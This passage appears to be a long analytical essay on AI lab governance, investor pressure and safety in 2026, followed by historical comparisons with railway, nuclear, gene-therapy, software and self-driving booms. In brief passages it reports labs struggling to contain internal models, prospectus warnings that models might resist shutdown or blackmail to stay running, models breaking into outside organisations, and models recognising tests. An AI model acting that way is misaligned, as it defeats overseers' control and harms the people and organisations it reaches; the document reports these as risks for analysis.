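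Investors did not visibly punish OpenAI for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The company raised $11 billion in early November, before or around the time it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether investors would have paid more if GPT-6.1 Astra had gone on sale. OpenAI had also postponed its listing, so it had no daily share price to worry about and no prospectus to amend. Anthropic, which released Opus 5.5, was weeks from selling shares. Two companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and their models also differed. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 passed the kind of tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

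On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

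Withholding a model for longer would be a harder choice for investors than delaying it a few weeks. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so it could not withhold new ones for long without losing customers. A model kept in-house could still speed up the company's research, but it could also do harm there if it escaped control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

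Shareholders barely reacted to the report of 24 November. Anthropic's stock had traded at around $87 on 20 November and closed at $91.88 on 27 November. On 30 November the company postponed pretraining its next model, and the shares jumped to $106.45. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, placed the announcement in the context of growing criticism from AI safety advocates, whom Anthropic had once counted among its closest allies.

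The contrast with September may partly reflect what different investors had to lose. A chipmaker loses sales if the whole industry slows down. Anthropic's shareholders faced a six-week delay, during which existing models would continue to earn money. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. An extension into the spring would be a better test of shareholders' patience.

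### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders could not have stopped the delay. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | Votes on ordinary matters |
| N | Google, Amazon and the Public Benefit Fund | No vote until the holder sells, when the shares become class A |
| F | The founders, who jointly hold a single share | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues |
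| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, with special rules for one seat |
| E | Employees, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters only |

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. They have no vote, but they can still influence the company as its suppliers and resellers.

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. The Trust's members can choose directors who care about safety, and those directors can replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a change to the safety framework. The Trust can't order a delay itself, and the founders and employees can overrule it by voting together. That would be easier than it sounds because both groups tend to trust Amodei. Thezvi thinks the Trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left, and that it looks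 like a general good-governance body without special expertise in AI safety.

The Trust has also been slow to use its powers. According to Obsolete, Time reported that the Trust was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024. Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in May 2025. Although a board can work with a vacancy, the delay is a bad sign because appointing directors is the Trust's main power.

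Founders with this much control can delay a release despite pressure from impatient shareholders, but they can also rush one over the Trust's objections. Safety at Anthropic therefore depends far more on these seven people's judgement than safety at OpenAI depended on its chief executive's in 2023, when four directors could dismiss him without anyone else's approval.

Unhappy shareholders can sell, which lowers the value of employees' shares and the price at which Anthropic can sell new ones. They can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against the public benefit in its charter. But only shareholders can enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth (about 24,000 shares at the offer price), whichever is less. A hospital that loses patients' records to one of Anthropic's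 agents could sue for damages, but not over how the directors balanced profit against the public benefit.

Lenders may have more influence than investors or boards. The interest rate on some of Anthropic's debt rises automatically if the company misses revenue targets, so the founders could not block the increase by winning a vote.

### What the 93 pages of risk factors commit Anthropic to

In the version of its prospectus published in October, Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks that could harm shareholders' investment. Many of these concern safety. CBS News reported that the company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. If AI systems build their successors, they could pass on flaws that people would find hard to detect or correct. Boston 25 News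 also reported the possibility that systems would take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention".

David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. But the disclosure doesn't oblige the company to do anything about that danger. Disclosing a danger mainly protects the company, because a shareholder who loses money to it will find it harder to win in court.

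A commitment is different because it specifies an action, and someone can check whether the company took it. Anthropic's statements and contracts vary widely in how specific and checkable they are.

| What Anthropic has said or signed | What happens if events turn out otherwise |
|---|---|
| New models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate (prospectus) | Nothing, if the warning was accurate when investors bought |
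| It will test for listed dangers and match its safeguards to them (safety framework) | California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, but the board can first change the policy |
| Outside evaluators will have access like employees' (Amodei's September essay) | Critics and job applicants may think less of it |
| It will pay Google $111 billion for cloud computing (contract) | Google can sue for the money |

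Courts would most readily enforce the promise that creates the strongest pressure for growth. Investors could change this by buying bonds whose interest rate rises when a lab skips an outside test, much as the terms of some of Anthropic's debt now depend on revenue.

Disclosure still has some value. In a 2021 case about Google's parent, Alphabet, a US appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as only a possibility when it has already happened. This gives Anthropic a reason to be open about accidents. It had already told the public in July that its models broke into three organisations, so investors could use that information to judge the warning that models "could" enter outside systems.

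The prospectus was also a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. In October, thezvi concluded from it that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Many people suspect that AI executives exaggerate the danger for profit. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described how people read Amodei's September essay as anything from a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale to a proposal much too weak for the danger. The suspicion combines two accusations, that warnings raise valuations and that they keep competitors out, and the evidence for each is different.

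A warning that an AI product might take over the internet could raise or lower the lab's valuation. It makes the product sound powerful enough to be worth a trillion dollars, but it also makes regulation more likely. Suppose investors think a lab has a 20% chance of being worth $5 trillion and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, with a 10% chance that new laws will halve whatever it is worth. They should value the lab at $950 billion. If a warning raises the chance of success to 25% and the chance of such laws to 30%, the valuation rises to about $1.06 trillion. If it raises the chance of success to 25% but the chance of such laws to 50%, the valuation falls to about $940 billion.

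The market evidence is mostly against the accusation. AI shares fell after the September essay, and investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell over the following two months, partly for other reasons. The jump on 30 November fits the accusation better, but other good news about Anthropic came out the same day. The prospectus also fits the accusation poorly, because if warning of danger helped sell shares, Anthropic should have stressed the danger there. Thezvi found that the company mentioned existential risk briefly, treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem and tried to sound like a normal business.

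The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion but made up little more than 1% of their stake, so the sales do not suggest that the founders thought they had talked the price up. This is weak evidence, because larger sales might have frightened buyers. A better reason to believe Amodei is that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he had a company to promote.

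A sincere warning about AI can also benefit the person who gives it. Boston 25 News described AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by appearing responsible. Quartz saw a January 2026 essay by Amodei as partly a positioning statement. Amodei says openly that he wants labs to compete on safety. In his second essay, he wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

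The accusation about competitors is more serious. Luria told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control its form, and "if they can do that, they can prevent competition". Testing rules do burden small companies more. If compulsory tests cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than a thousandth of its annual revenue at October's pace, while a start-up with $100 million in annual sales would pay half.

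Amodei's proposals would also protect the leading companies. He wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", and acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. Competition law exists partly to stop market leaders from agreeing to limit what they produce. He also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and on using American models' answers to train other models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Whatever their merits for national security, those measures would hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

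A slowdown protects the leading AI companies from competition only if it applies to every developer. The analyst Dan Ives warned investors in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down alone, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra both gave rivals that chance, and a company that wanted only to keep competitors out would have done neither. Lawmakers can reduce the remaining suspicion of that motive by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, so that those rules fall on the companies asking for regulation.

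## How safety fared in earlier technology booms

Investors have often funded a technology before engineers understood how it could fail. Railways, nuclear reactors, gene therapy, internet software and self-driving cars each attracted a rush of investment, and each had inspectors, testers or reviewers whose job was to find the dangers. Courts, regulators and historians have since worked out in some detail what went wrong, which nobody can yet do for AI.

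### Britain's railway mania

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, describes the British railway boom of the 1840s as by many measures the greatest technology mania in history. A company needed an Act of Parliament to build a line, so official records show how quickly the boom came and went. Galton, in *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, counted 270 railway Acts in 1846, which allowed companies to raise £132.6 million and build 4,538 miles of line. In 1849 Parliament authorised 16 miles. Odlyzko estimated that the mania took capital worth 15 to 20% of Britain's GDP over several years. Goldman Sachs projected spending of $581 billion on US AI projects in 2026 alone, roughly 2% of American GDP.

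Railway safety practice consisted mainly of inspecting a line before it opened. Government inspectors could and did postpone openings. Galton's report for 1858 reprinted their objections to more than thirty stretches of new line. Engineers also tested bridges by running heavy trains over them in public, and sometimes this was the only full-scale test a bridge got.

Robert Stephenson, one of the country's leading engineers, designed a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester. He first planned five arches, but the riverbed could not support that much masonry, so he chose three spans of 98 feet each. Each was nearly ten feet longer than any existing span of the same type, according to *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013). Foundries could not cast a girder that long in one piece, so Stephenson bolted three castings end to end. Cast iron is strong when squeezed but weak when stretched, so he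 added wrought-iron bars to take the tension. The cast iron alone could carry about 1.5 times its expected load, and he couldn't calculate how much strength the bars added. His formula for strength came from tests on much shorter girders.

The bridge passed its inspection in October 1846, when three linked trains weighing about 90 tons crossed it. A girder had already cracked, and Stephenson had replaced the section, blaming a fault in the casting. Painters later saw the girders sag by several inches under passing trains, but Taylor (2013), in *Iron, Engineering and Architectural History in Crisis*, found that apparently nobody told Stephenson. On 24 May 1847 he had workers spread ballast over the deck because he feared that cinders from the engines would set fire to the timbers. This untested safety measure added about 18 tons and helped to bring down a span under the next train, killing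 five people.

The inquest jury blamed no individual, only "so brittle and treacherous a metal as cast iron". Joseph Locke, another leading engineer, blamed officials who demanded wide spans so that ships could pass. According to Hansard's *Railway Accidents*, Sir George Clerk, a former minister at the Board of Trade, replied in Parliament that engineers alone were responsible and should have refused the work if they thought it unsafe.

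The jury's concern about cast iron had some basis. According to Hansard, Edward Strutt, the head of the Railway Commissioners, told Parliament that engineers knew enough about cast iron under steady pressure but too little about how it behaved when heavy trains crossed it at speed. The commissioners asked every railway company for a list of its cast-iron bridges, and told companies to prop up any doubtful ones and run trains over them slowly. A royal commission then tested the effect of moving loads, and reported in 1849 that girders that were strong under a still load tended to break after fewer than 900 repetitions of a moving one.

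Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the most famous engineer of the day, thought official rules would "embarrass and shackle the progress of improvement". He wanted engineers to be free to choose their materials, though he avoided cast iron himself whenever he could. Railways gave up Stephenson's design but kept many simpler cast-iron bridges. One at Inverythan in Scotland broke in 1882 because of a hidden casting flaw, killing eight people. An expert review recommended replacing these bridges only after another failed at Norwood Junction in 1891, 44 years after the Dee collapse.

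The boom contributed indirectly to the Dee collapse. Stephenson chose long spans because of the riverbed, not because shareholders were impatient. But the boom had engineers building hundreds of structures at once, and they commonly copied any bridge that hadn't yet failed because they had no time to see how the first ones aged.

### The rush to order nuclear reactors

General Electric started the American nuclear boom in 1963 by offering to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear power could compete with coal. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies lost heavily on 14 such plants, and the low prices misled many utilities about what later plants would cost, according to Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967,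 when nuclear plants made up 49% of the generating capacity they bought.

The federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants. According to official histories from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor size grew faster than operating experience. Manufacturers were selling plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when none above about 200 megawatts had run for long. By the time the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants.

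A larger reactor core gives off more heat after it shuts down, but manufacturers did not enlarge containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission task force concluded that a melting core might break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety therefore depended on cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested.

Between 1965 and 1970, the agency's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% while the number of reviewers grew by about 50%, leaving each reviewer with almost five times as much work. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly. Outside testers of AI models have faced a similar increase in work, but some of their testing periods have become shorter. Unlike a utility, which could not build without a permit, an AI lab can release a model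 before its testers have finished.

The AEC was not short of money, but in 1971 540 of its roughly 7,000 employees worked on regulation. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on it. According to the NRC, other AEC offices worried that keen regulators might interfere with their programmes and saw advantages in keeping them "isolated, limited in size, and overburdened with work". The AEC also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor, much as OpenAI later refused chips to its own safety team.

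Some of the delayed research took place in late 1970 and early 1971, when researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the emergency coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the cooling systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission's calculation methods had not predicted it. The agency withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, partly because it feared that a public debate would slow down reactor orders. When the results became public, the secrecy damaged the agency's credibility more than the tests had.

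In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The instruments did not make this clear to the operators. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on.

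The reactor received its construction permit in 1969, during the boom, but it's hard to say how far the boom caused the accident. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, the danger that the huge new plants made most frightening. With fewer plants to license, they might have had time to notice a faulty valve. But they might still have missed it, because neither they nor the industry had thought much about how small faults and human error could combine.

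Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission and given regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics wanted the split because they thought the agency promoting nuclear power should not also regulate it, while President Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and opened an office to study reports from working plants. Faster licensing is now a federal aim again. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reported in July that the government had ordered a sweeping revision of the NRC's rules to expand the reactor fleet, and warned that the changes must not undermine public trust in the agency's independence.

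Congress had also limited the nuclear industry's losses from accidents before the boom began. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million of damage per reactor. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago without more insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of government coverage. As in the two-firm race model, limiting their losses gave companies less reason to be careful, although the industry might not have existed without the Act.

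### Gene therapy and researchers' financial stakes

Gene therapy is meant to treat disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus to carry them. By the mid-1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $200 million a year on it. A panel that reviewed this spending in 1995 found that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit and that researchers and their sponsors had oversold the results, but investors were still hopeful.

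James Wilson, a leader in the field, directed an institute at the University of Pennsylvania and had founded Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. By 1999 Genovo was paying the institute more than $4 million a year, a substantial part of its budget. According to Steinbrook, Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of the company's equity and the university held 3.2%. Estimates of the value of Wilson's stake range from $13.5 million to about $33 million, though he says he made far less.

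The trial had plenty of formal safeguards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve it, patients had to give informed consent, and a university committee reviewed conflicts of interest. Zimmer (2013) reported that Wilson could not have any contact with the participants because of his stake. That rule did not address the institute's dependence on Genovo's money.

Jesse Gelsinger joined the trial at 18 to help people who were sicker than he was. Medication kept his rare metabolic disorder largely under control. He died on 17 September 1999, four days after an injection of the virus. FDA investigators found that his liver function was too poor and his ammonia level too high when he entered the trial. The researchers had not told participants that monkeys had died after higher doses or that earlier patients had suffered serious side effects, according to Live Science's *A tragic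 gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*.

Wilson denied that money had affected the study and said nobody could have predicted so violent a reaction (Distillations). Jesse's father, Paul, thought the financial ties had blinded everyone involved to visible dangers. "These were not bad men", he wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*. Both may be right, because the immune reaction may well have been unpredictable, but the team needed no new science to exclude a patient with too much ammonia in his blood. Nobody can show that Genovo's money caused the lapses. Researchers with no financial stake can also overlook bad news when they want a scientific success, and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan recalled in WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* that Wilson's group believed it had adjusted for the problems in animals.

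In January 2000 the FDA suspended human research at the institute, which the university later closed. The government sued, and a 2005 settlement barred Wilson from leading human trials for several years. American gene therapy slumped for about a decade, according to Bloomberg's *Doctor whose drug killed teen returns*. By the mid-2010s investors had returned, and a dozen listed gene-therapy companies were worth a combined $20 billion.

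During this second boom, Wilson was among those urging caution. In 2018 his group reported that high doses of a newer virus had poisoned monkeys and piglets. In 2020 and 2021, four boys died in the company Audentes's high-dose trial of a muscle-disease treatment. This case is harder to judge than Gelsinger's because the disease kills many children early and the boys already had liver problems that made the treatment riskier. Still, stricter consent rules had not settled how far to raise a dose in a new kind of patient.

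### The dot-com boom and Microsoft's halt

American venture capitalists invested more than $100 billion in 2000, and the Nasdaq index peaked that March after rising more than sixfold since the start of 1995. Software companies connected their products to the internet as fast as they could. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a former Microsoft employee recalled the bad security decisions that Microsoft and others made at the time in a rush to market. Microsoft issued patches when people found flaws, but the owner of each computer had to install them.

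In July 2001 a program called Code Red spread by itself through a flaw in Microsoft's web server and infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier. Another such program, Nimda, followed in September. In December, the security specialist Michael Howard spent two hours explaining software vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, and gave him a book on the subject, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

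On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to put security ahead of new features. He justified this on commercial grounds, saying that customers would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the company's new products (Redmond Magazine, *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo*, 2002). It was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the company's top leadership.

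The Windows division then stopped writing new code for its next server system. In February, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reported that the halt was planned to last one month, but it lasted two, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. More than 8,500 engineers learned to write safer code and searched the existing code for flaws. The effort cost more than $100 million in six months, according to *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002).

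The attacks are a better explanation for Microsoft's halt than the bust giving it time for safety, although the halt came almost two years after the Nasdaq's peak. Microsoft held more than $35 billion in cash and could have afforded the same halt in 1999. It also had over 90% of the market for desktop operating systems, so few customers could leave while they waited. An AI lab whose customers can switch to a rival's model the same day would lose far more business during a two-month halt.

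Microsoft made the change permanent. eWeek's *Microsoft Security Efforts Just the Beginning* reported that every product now had to pass a security review before release, and the company later built security checks into each stage of its software development. Security took longer to improve, because two months of review could not repair years of code already on customers' machines. In an email of 23 January 2003, Gates wrote that few people in the industry had fully foreseen the scale of the new risks (Singer 2003, *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*). Two days later a program called Slammer infected some 75,000 computers running Microsoft's database software, most of them within ten minutes. Slammer exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier.

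### Self-driving cars

The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investments and deals in self-driving technology announced between 2014 and 2017. Uber entered the field in 2015. Its then chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in 2016 that the company would be finished if a rival developed self-driving cars first and offered cheaper rides. His argument was about competition, but the investors who had funded Uber's growth had as much reason to worry as he did.

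American law required no safety approval before a company tested self-driving cars on public roads, and Arizona had few rules of its own. The main safeguard was a person in the driver's seat who could take over. Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record data, but in late 2017 it cut this to one. The New York Times later reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, was averaging about 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently, but that can't explain a more than 400-fold difference.

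On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and each time the label changed it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

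The NTSB found that the immediate cause of the crash was that the woman in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division or safety manager, and it seldom checked recordings to see whether its drivers were paying attention. Five days before the crash, a manager had emailed executives to warn that the cars were in accidents too often and that the drivers needed better supervision.

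Uber stopped testing for nine months after the crash. It put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay and taught the software to expect people anywhere on the road. When the company replayed the sensor data through the new software, the simulated car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made these changes in less than a year, so they were within its engineers' ability. The crash did not deter investors for long. In April 2019, SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso put $1 billion into the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber handed the unit over to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

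On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise's staff played a video of the crash without saying aloud that the car had dragged her, and a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. Regulators might otherwise have treated the crash as a freak accident, but three weeks later California suspended the company's permits.

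General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The firm may have gone easy on its clients, so its criticism of the leadership is more credible than its finding about intent. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

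Waymo worked in the same market in the same years. It began as a Google project in 2009 and did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. Although this was the company's own study, it used crash reports that Waymo must file with regulators, so others can check most of the data. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

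Long-term funding probably helped Waymo, whose parent company supported it from advertising profits for eleven years before Waymo took outside investment in 2020. But Cruise also had a wealthy parent. Waymo's longer experience and more cautious expansion seem at least as important, and its managers chose that caution during the same boom in which Uber removed the second driver from its test cars.

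### Separating haste from ignorance

A company in a hurry may skip a check it knows how to do. Even if it does every known check, the technology can still fail in a way nobody has seen before. More time would prevent skipped checks, but it helps with unknown dangers only if people use it to run new experiments.

| Harm | What some people already knew | What was poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| Dee Bridge, 1847 | A girder had cracked, and the bridge sagged under trains | How repeated moving loads weaken cast iron |
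| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere | How a small fault and a confusing control room could lead to a meltdown |
| Gelsinger's death, 1999 | Monkeys had died, and his ammonia level was too high | Why his body reacted so violently |
| Code Red, 2001 | Attackers had used the same type of flaw since 1988 | How fast an attack could spread across a much larger internet |
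| Uber crash, 2018 | People cross roads anywhere, and a lone driver's attention wanders | Very little |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Staff knew about it before they met regulators | How the software would respond to a person under the car |

Uber's crash is the clearest case of haste. Gelsinger's death is the next clearest, because the trial's own entry rules would have excluded him if they had been followed. The Dee Bridge collapse is a mixed case. Nobody had measured how moving trains weaken a girder, but the foundry could have tested one with the weight on the side where the track would rest, instead of spreading it evenly. At Three Mile Island, the important knowledge existed but was scattered in separate places.

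Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. The painters' measurements are famous because the bridge fell. Other bridges must have sagged and cracked in the 1840s and stood for decades without anyone writing a report on them, and an engineer who stopped work at every warning would have built very little.

The AI accidents of summer 2026 include both kinds of failure. Anthropic and its testing partner left test systems connected to the internet, a mistake that a checklist could have prevented. Models' tendency to recognise tests is closer to the problem with cast iron, because testers can see it happening but don't yet know how to correct for it.

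### Booms without disasters and disasters without booms

These five booms are a poor sample because each is famous partly for what went wrong. If history contained 20 technology booms and 20 quiet periods, and ten of each included a serious accident, booms would have no effect on safety. But a writer who picked five booms with accidents would still find an accident in every boom studied.

A boom also produces more accidents because more gets built. Galton's figures show that Britain had 2,036 miles of railway open at the end of 1843 and 5,127 five years later. Even if engineers had been as careful as before, there would have been about two and a half times as many bridges that could fail. Showing that a boom made engineers careless would require the number of failures per bridge, which nobody seems to have collected for the 1840s.

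Some rapid build-outs have been safe. France committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil shock, and by the end of 1999 it had built 58 reactors of the same general type as Three Mile Island's. None has had a meltdown. The state utility built long series of a few standard designs, so when engineers found a fault in one reactor, they knew what to look for in dozens of others. American utilities, by contrast, bought different designs from four manufacturers and used a variety of builders. France's programme shows that fast construction can be safe, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of speculative money, because it relied on state-backed borrowing and had no share-price mania. The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s was speculative, but it hurt investors financially rather than endangering people, because the cables they lost fortunes on simply went unused.

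Disasters also happen when investors are calm or absent. The Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm in December 1879, killing at least 59 people. It had opened only the year before, three decades after the Railway Mania ended, though Velez calls it another victim of the mania. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators of a Soviet state reactor turned off its safety systems for a test and lost control. In French gene-therapy trials that began in 1999, doctors gave babies with no working immune system a new gene, which saved most of them. From 2002, several of the children developed leukaemia because the gene had entered their DNA in the wrong place. The doctors had known of this danger in theory but thought it unlikely, and there is little reason to think investors hurried them.

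Political ambition can have the same effect as an investment boom. In 1956, years before utilities rushed to buy reactors, a company wanted to build an advanced type of reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers concluded that they lacked the information to say it would be safe. The AEC, under pressure from Congress to show progress, issued a construction permit anyway. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do so, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The reactor partly melted in 1966 when a loose metal plate blocked coolant, though it released no significant radiation. Officials who want to beat China to advanced AI could make the same choice even with no investors involved.

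Investment led companies to put many railway bridges, large reactors and test cars into use before anyone had long experience with the first few. The evidence that it led anyone to drop a particular safety check is weaker. The best example is Uber's removal of the second driver from its test cars, and even there, fear of losing to Waymo may have mattered more than shareholders' wishes.

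## What studies of other industries find about money, deadlines and accidents

Famous accidents can't show how often a boom makes companies careless, because people rarely write about the cases where nothing went wrong. Economists instead collect records on thousands of workplaces, flights or drug approvals, including the uneventful ones, and compare those under pressure with the rest.

Frontier labs offer no such data. There are only a few of them, they disclose testing periods only when they choose to, and Anthropic has published its safety share for a single week. Bengio (2025) warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that governments will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new AI without much scientific evidence. The 2026 papers by Tsoy and Gan don't fill this gap because they present mathematical models, and neither does the race experiment of the same year, which used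 volunteers playing a game.

Other industries keep better records, but the studies measure different kinds of pressure. A company may neglect safety because it is short of money, close to a profit target, overwhelmed with orders, facing a deadline or afraid of a rival. An AI lab in a boom may face only some of these pressures.

### Companies short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched official US injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 companies. The records covered 25,380 workplaces, and 7,918 of them appeared more than once, so the economists could compare the same workplace in different years. They also adjusted for trends in each industry and state.

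An increase in debt equal to 22% of a company's assets (one standard deviation) was associated with 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept the worker off work for at least a day. A company's current injuries were unrelated to its later debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

Because bad managers might both run up debts and neglect safety, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The last column gives their estimates for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

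| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with profits abroad gained | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Companies with large debts falling due lost | 11.9% more |
| Oil-price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other businesses gained when oil rose | 8.4% fewer |

Each test has weaknesses. In the credit crisis test, the two groups of companies came from different industries, and their injury rates were already following different trends before the crisis. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. But three tests based on unrelated events are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. An older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at indebted firms, but its sample was small and it didn't compare each firm with itself over time.

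Cohn and Wardlaw also estimated that an injury costs a company about $99,000, but they advise treating the figure with caution. If it is roughly right, companies short of cash skip precautions that would have paid for themselves, as expected from the earlier example of the $10 million safeguard.

Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained the power to push for lower costs. The revenue conditions on part of Anthropic's chip financing create a milder form of this pressure.

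In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986, in an industry where accidents hurt customers as well as staff. When an airline's operating margin, its profit as a share of revenue, rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The relation was stronger when she compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones, so it doesn't simply reflect well-managed airlines being both safer and more profitable.

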